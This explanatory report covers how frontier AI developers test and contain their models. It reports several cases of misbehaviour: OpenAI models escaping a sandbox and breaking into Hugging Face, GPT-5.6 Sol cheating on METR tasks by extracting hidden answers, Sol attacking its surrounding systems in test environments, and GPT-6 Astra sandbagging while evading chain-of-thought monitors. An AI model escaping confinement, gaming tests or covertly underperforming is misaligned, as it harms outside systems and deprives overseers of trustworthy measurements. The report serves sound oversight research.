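# What frontier AI developers know about their models' capabilities, and how well they contain them

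## Background: models, test environments and the case for trusting developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models and also do most of the work of assessing how dangerous they are. They test what a model can do, decide which safeguards it needs, run it on computers they control and publish the results. Governments and the public mostly learn about a model from its maker. The question of whether to trust this arrangement became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

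The arrangement is easiest to see by following a single model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI changed its procedures while building it and then described the changes.

### Training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only a short account of how the model was made. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra on a wide range of data and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Through this process, Astra learned to write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers.

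Many training tasks require a model to do more than write text, so models act on real computers even during training. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Its harness is the software that gives it those tools, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The run environment consists of the computers, networks, credentials and tools that the agent can reach during a run. A sandbox is a run environment that its builders intend to seal off from other systems. In its technical report on the July break-in, OpenAI wrote that it gave each run a separate container (a walled-off portion of a computer) with a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and controlled the container's network connections separately. Some runs had no internet access by design, while others could browse or download packages within limits.

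During training, protection comes mainly from the environment and whoever is monitoring it, because the model is still learning to refuse harmful requests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the July break-in, including part of Astra's. OpenAI tightened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring, continued smaller work under stricter rules, and restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28. Outsiders could not observe any of this directly, and they know about the pause because OpenAI announced it.

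### Testing

Developers test a model partly to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

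OpenAI ran most of Astra's tests itself. In some, the company's security experts supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas or steer its research. Outside organizations also tested the model before release, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber skills. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

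Much of this testing takes place with safeguards switched off, because safeguards can lower a model's score by making it refuse questions. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning line, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. Taken at face value, the raw score would have put Astra below the warning line largely because it refused questions.

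A developer needs to know what its model can do when it doesn't refuse, because refusals can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around the model's training, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the company's protective software. To test a model without safeguards, the developer can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety training. SecureBio tested an ordinary pre-release version of Astra and a helpful-only one, both with the classifiers off.

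Removing safeguards is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Elicitation also requires good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, better tools or more time might have produced a higher score.

The practice is risky because it gives a model that may have dangerous skills a task such as breaking into a computer, with the usual restraints removed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic wrote that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Containment means keeping a model's effects within the run environment and the scope that its developer authorized. The developer does not always own that environment. Anthropic runs some of its cybersecurity tests on systems that outside partners build, and Irregular tested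 Astra in sandboxes that, by Irregular's account, had no access to the public internet.

### Internal deployment

AI companies use new models internally, often before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the subject, calls this internal deployment. Employees use the models to write code, analyze experiments and help build the next model, so an internal model may have access to systems that customers cannot access.

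OpenAI decided that Astra needed safeguards even here. It encrypted the stored copies of the model and restricted access to them. Before staff could use the model, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it respects limits and instructions. OpenAI then kept access narrow for an initial period. A monitor (a system that reads a model's reasoning and actions) covered all work in which Astra used tools, and could page a person with the power to stop it. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these conditions until it did.

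Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of testing or release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent." California's SB 53 now requires developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose or make public.

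Some models never leave this stage. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use the unreleased "Model 2". The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it has no plans to release.

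### Release

OpenAI restored the safeguards it had removed for testing before Astra went on sale. The model refuses many harmful requests. Classifiers scan conversations about biology and cybersecurity, and a second, slower system examines whatever they flag and can block the answer. OpenAI also added a version of its internal monitor, which looks for signs that the model is exceeding a user's instructions and can halt the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor halts the conversation. OpenAI at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

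The public receives the system card at release. Astra's is long and often frank, but its chapter on safeguards summarizes an internal report that OpenAI keeps private, partly because the details could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group drew on that report for its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Anyone with an ordinary account can now experiment with Astra, but only with the safeguards on, so an outside researcher cannot simply repeat the tests behind the Critical rating.

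### How self-assessment became the norm

No law initially gave developers this role. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Under such a policy, a company names the abilities that would worry it, tests for them, and states what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one that September, committing to pause development if adequate protections were not ready before a model reached the next level of capability.

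Governments then endorsed the approach. In May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signed by sixteen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The companies were to take input from governments and other trusted parties, but they themselves set the thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. They also promised to be transparent with the public, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They agreed to explain how, "if at all," governments, academics and the public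 took part in assessing their models' risks.

By early 2026, twelve companies, including Anthropic, had such frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Companies have since had to fit their policies to the resulting laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, refers to Californian and European rules, and covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

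Companies can still rewrite these policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause, on the grounds that a company that stopped alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals. It also introduced the risk report, a periodic document in which a developer estimates and justifies the overall risk from its models, including unreleased ones that add significant risk. A system card, by contrast, covers one model at a time. Williams and Freund welcomed the change but noted that Anthropic is still in effect "grading its own homework," because the new documents rely largely on self-reporting.

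### The argument for trust

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that put the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings at "low," up from "very low," as Axios reported. A reader who wants to know whether to believe such a statement needs to see what it rests on. Other industries where failures kill people have a tool for this, the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument for trusting frontier developers, set out in the same spirit, has four premises:

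1. Tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities before those abilities matter.
2. The run environment confines the model.
3. When something fails, the developer notices in time.
4. The developer reports what it knows, fully and promptly.

If all four hold, then others can rely on a developer's statement that risk is low.

The word "before" in the premise about tests is hard to satisfy, because a model can do damage during internal use or during the test itself. Results that arrive in time for release may therefore arrive too late. Anthropic observes that developers run safety tests before release because they do not yet know what a model can do. They must therefore decide how strong to make the test environment before they have the results that would show how strong it needs to be.

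Confinement can fail in two ways. In a misconfiguration, someone has left a boundary open by mistake, so a model can cross it without breaking anything. In an escape, a model crosses a closed boundary by exploiting a flaw in it. Either may do little harm if a monitor or an employee catches it within minutes. Quick detection can therefore make up for some weakness in confinement, which is why the premise about noticing failures matters so much. What counts as "in time" depends on how fast the model works and what it can reach.

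Statements about risk also mix claims about ability, meaning what a model can do, with claims about disposition, meaning what it tends to do. The two can move in opposite directions. By OpenAI's measures, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at getting out of confinement but less inclined to try. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software of the kind that helps to confine its models, and Astra defeated 10 of them while Sol defeated one. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks in a simulated test environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A developer may call a risk low because the model lacks the ability or because it lacks the inclination, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Disposition is also easier to change than ability. A helpful-only version of a model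 keeps much of its skill but loses its trained reluctance.

A developer can also be honest and still be wrong about its own model. On September 22, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle medical questions, because the company had set up the original evaluation wrongly. A developer can make such an error without intending to mislead anyone. Even if it promptly reports everything it knows, its report can contain only what its tests and monitors detected. Penalties for false statements might deter a company from knowingly withholding the truth, but they wouldn't prevent this kind of error.

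## What a test score shows about what a model can do

A model that breaks into a realistic practice network has shown that it can, even if later attempts fail. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool, run out of time, misread the instructions or refused to try, and it could even have underperformed on purpose. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. To call a model safe because it lacks an ability, a developer needs an upper bound, a level the model won't exceed under any conditions it is likely to meet, and a score alone doesn't provide one.

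A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model's successes are genuine. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or remember it from its training data. It can also get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. This has spoiled at least one important measurement of a frontier model, described below.

### What moves a score

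GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much test conditions can affect a score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the model on the same set of games.

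The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. As a game goes on, the model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on building on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it acts:

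| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled Astra's score with the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter runs also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with roughly $26,000 to $50,000 for each Standard run. A tester who had only the Standard harness could have spent about $240,000 trying every effort setting and still concluded that Astra fails at more than a third of this benchmark.

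OpenAI had already run into the problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. The two settings were again retained reasoning and compaction. Once OpenAI switched them on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

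OpenAI looked for the missing settings because the low score was embarrassing. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities benefits a developer because it means fewer restrictions and an easier release. The developer then has much less reason to ask whether it set up the test badly, although the same kind of mistake could make the score understate what the model can do.

Which of the two scores is right depends on the purpose. ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because every model faces the same conditions. According to TNW, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% circulated widely, and TNW published it too, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The higher figure is the relevant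 one for judging danger, because both attackers and the developer's own staff will use whichever harness works best.

Tools can raise performance in the same way. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautions that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no comparable help. That is a fair objection to comparing Astra with people, but it matters less for safety, because anyone who misuses a model will probably give it tools too.

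A test score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The chance over many attempts is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry without consequences. If a failed attempt alerts the defender, the relevant figure is closer to the single-attempt rate.

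Safeguards can lower a score, as refusals did in Astra's biology test, so testers ask for versions of the model without safeguards. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version it calls "railfree". Further training is harder to account for. Someone who obtains a copy of a model can train it on the skill they want, and a developer can estimate the effect only by doing some of that training itself.

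Elicitation is largely a search through possible setups, with no natural stopping point. If a tester fails to find a better setup, someone else may still find one.

### Ruling an ability out

Even with the best possible setup, a model that is capable of a task can fail every attempt by chance. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper bound.

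A model with a success rate below 5% could still do a lot of harm. If the true rate were 1%, the model would have a 55% chance of failing all 60 attempts in the test. But if many copies of it were at work and made 10,000 attempts in total, about 100 would succeed.

More attempts lower the ceiling, but slowly. Reaching 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000. Running that many soon becomes impractical if each attempt takes an agent hours and an expert has to review the transcript (the record of the agent's reasoning and actions).

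The calculation also assumes that each attempt provides new information, which often isn't true. A tester might build six tasks and have the model try each one ten times. If the model either can or cannot do a given task, all ten tries at it will have the same result, so the tester has six independent results instead of 60. If the model fails all six tasks, the ceiling is about 39%.

The ceiling also applies only to the conditions of the test. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Repeating that test would have produced a more precise estimate close to 62.7%, but it would not have revealed the 99.9%. Statistical confidence intervals account for random variation but not for whatever the tester failed to try, which may be the larger source of error.

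Developers and evaluators can still make a reasonable case that a model lacks an ability when it performs far below the level that would be dangerous. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors in terms of automating AI research or operating on its own outside human control. Even if the estimate was off by a factor of two, the model was still far from able to run a research program. This kind of argument requires a scale that extends well past the model's level, and frontier models have since reached the end of the one METR was using.

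### Time horizons and the end of the scale

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. To estimate it, METR first establishes how long each task in its collection takes people, then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve gives the probability of success on a task of human length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon describes success on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. A horizon of eleven hours doesn't mean that the agent works for eleven hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long.

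The estimate is reliable only if the collection includes tasks that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new collection of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, soon reached the limits of what this collection could measure. METR put the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours," with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the tasks take 16 hours or more, so one extra success or failure among them changes the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR doesn't trust its tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours, which is why it wrote "at least," but the confidence interval shows that the horizon could also be shorter than that.

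With Sol, METR ran into a second difficulty. The evaluators count a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids, and METR detected this in Sol more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the decision:

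| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, although it may have just found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks.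 METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also mentions cheating among apparently successful runs of long tasks, so the problem isn't limited to Sol.

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This inference was sensible but weaker than the one METR had been able to make about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR placed Sol near the trend because models usually fall there, and this reasoning would fail for a model that had jumped well ahead. METR also said that it had focused on ability because it considers a lack of ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss-of-control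 risk from current models. If so, the case for safety relied most on ability just as the main way of measuring it was becoming unreliable.

To calculate time horizons, METR treats the time humans need for each task as known, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The trend held up well, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

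In a March 2026 note on its own modeling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. One method of correcting for errors in the human times suggested that the estimates for frontier models might be about 30% too high, but METR couldn't rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Some of these adjustments raise the estimates and others lower them, so there is no obvious way to correct the numbers.

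Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always require equal improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These problems are tolerable for someone who wants to know how fast the field is moving, but more serious for a developer deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

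METR has since extended its scale. On November 20, 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

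This difference between work that a computer can check and work that requires judgment is part of a broader criticism of time horizons. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks and so greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do in real workplaces. Its main evidence is internal company data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Those rates imply a 50% horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, well below the lowest of METR's three values for Sol. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the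 systems that run finished models.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a model with a horizon of sixteen hours can replace a researcher for two days. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't dangerous. People who use a model at work usually aren't trying to find the limits of its abilities, so their success rates are lower bounds too. In cybersecurity, an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. METR's progress report lists finding software vulnerabilities among the kinds of work where progress is easy to verify and where agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Weak judgment may hold a model back much more in research than in hacking.

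### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers still have to decide which safeguards a model needs, even though they have no firm upper bound on what it can do. A capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer about whether the model has reached it. When the evidence supports neither answer, the outcome depends on which one the developer treats as the default.

On August 7, 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This meant that OpenAI's evidence was too weak to show that Astra lacked Critical abilities, not that Astra had shown them. The company chose caution and would not treat this gap in evidence as proof of safety. On September 1 it formally designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later it began to release the model.

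OpenAI has since rated the next models in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on their system card. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released at that level. The biology results were mixed, with slightly lower scores on the tests for the High threshold and slightly higher ones on the tests for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident of this.

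Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with producing known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage. The company judges that its strongest models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic can place a model at CB-1 based on evidence of what it can do, or on enough doubt to justify caution, but placing it below CB-2 requires an upper bound on what it can do. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps people build a novel biological weapon, so the upper bound has to come from related tasks and expert judgment.

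The most direct way to study such help is to give people laboratory work and see whether a model makes them better at it. One randomized trial did this with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Of the participants with access to the models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. On its face, this suggests that AI gave no useful help.

However, the trial had little power to rule out a benefit from AI access. If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation on that basis gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI access from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The participants were also beginners, who may not have known how to get the most from a model, so weak elicitation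 could also explain the result.

The trial's timing also limits its usefulness. Researchers have to recruit participants, wait while they do slow laboratory work and then analyze the results, and developers release new models in the meantime. The trial is useful evidence about the models of mid-2025. A developer making a decision about a model in late 2026 can use it only by assuming that the newer model helps novices about as much, which is what the developer needs to find out.

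Supporters of the current system reasonably reply that a developer doesn't need to measure a dangerous ability exactly if it applies strong safeguards whenever it cannot rule that ability out. Overestimating the model wastes some effort and loses the developer some business, but it hurts nobody. On this view, tests only have to give warning early enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's handling of Astra's cybersecurity rating fits this description fairly well.

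Caution of this kind has drawbacks, including for people who want to use the model for good. OpenAI's early limits on advanced cybersecurity work with Astra meant that many defenders who could have used it to find flaws in their own systems had to wait. The commercial cost also gives companies a motive to resist the next designation or rewrite the threshold, and the evidence will usually be vague enough that they can. A precautionary rating also still needs something to prompt it, and OpenAI's August 7 announcement came weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

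A rating is also little help in deciding how strong the safeguards should be. GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and so have the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI describes as the most capable it has released for cybersecurity. Any later model that is more capable will get the same rating, so an engineer building a sandbox for it will still need measurements of what it could break through.

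## When test behaviour hides what a model can do

A better harness or more attempts can correct a score that is too low by accident, but they may not help if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness may still do its best, but one that decides on its own to sandbag must have some idea that its score will matter.

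Suppose a tester asks a model to find a security flaw in a program. If the model fails because it had no way to run the program, the cause is weak elicitation. If it replies that it won't look for flaws, it has refused. If it misreads a line of code and reports a flaw that isn't there, it has made an ordinary error. If it finds the flaw but reports that the program is sound, because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions, it is sandbagging. If it says the program looks artificial and concludes that this is a test, it is showing evaluation awareness, whatever it then does about the flaw.

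A refusal is usually easy to spot, but a deliberate error can look identical to an ordinary one. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is a shortfall from the model's true ability, which the tester may not know. The test is usually meant to measure that ability.

Sandbagging undermines conclusions about what a model can do. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, a tester can calculate that its success rate is below 1%, but only by assuming that it tried every time. A model that is holding back could just as easily fail 3,000 times, which would make the tester more confident in a false conclusion.

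Evaluation awareness mainly undermines conclusions about how a model tends to behave. If a model recognizes a test and behaves well, the tester learns how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. It may behave the same way in real use, but the tester can't conclude that from the test.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To check whether a method uncovers hidden ability, researchers need to know what the model can really do, so most have studied models that they themselves caused to hide an ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this developer-induced sandbagging and distinguishes it from model-initiated sandbagging, which emerges from what a model has learned.

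In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. The researchers used this method to hide skills in writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions. They distinguish between having a capability, meaning that some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and showing it on the prompts a tester uses.

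The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skills through further training, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor examples recovered less, no matter how many they used. When they had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the skill in coding and explaining bugs. It worked less well in math, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

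These results were encouraging, but the models were small and used a simple rule to hide their skills. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had learned the rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues also warned that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to identify models that sandbag, or hide some of their ability. The researchers came from FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some of the other three had odd behaviours intended to raise false alarms. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had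 made them.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was fit to deploy.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 worked examples. It caught Cedar, whose scores jumped after training on one example. But it did not have time to train Oak, the other sandbagger, on the kind of task where it was underperforming, and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of that model. The team's final answers were right for two of the five models, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each.

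The training method did better than the team. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers' full performance, while examples from other tests did not work. But training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

The study had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few for a reliable detection rate. Its setup also resembles a dishonest developer trying to fool an inspector more than a model hiding an ability for its own reasons. Such a model might reveal the deception in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the tester's methods and be harder to catch.

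### Models told to underperform

Researchers can also tell a model to do badly, which tests whether it can sandbag but not whether it is inclined to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a broad multiple-choice exam and then asked the models to aim for particular scores. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging. Developers work hard to improve both abilities, so models are likely to get better at sandbagging even if nobody trains them to.

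Coding tasks seemed to offer some protection against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to heighten models' awareness of a test led them to underperform on other tasks. On coding tasks, the models wrote that they intended to sandbag but then produced correct code. OpenAI's tests suggest that this protection is weakening. When OpenAI told its models to sandbag on an internal software benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but GPT-6 Astra did.

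OpenAI also told both models to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it told them to avoid detection as well, a monitor that checked the chain of thought for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also covers the models' actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

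Neuropsychologists have long had to detect patients who fake poor memory or other impairments, and one way they do it is by using only their scores on a multiple-choice test. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get 25 right on average and has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer.

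*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models. When told to underperform, the models favored answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the method had little to detect. A model can also evade the method by staying far above chance, as Astra did on WMDP, where its score of 68.9% made it look like a somewhat less knowledgeable model.

### What arises without instruction

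Evaluation awareness, unlike the sandbagging in these experiments, has appeared in many models without anyone asking for it. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that Apollo first saw spontaneous awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggested in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test.

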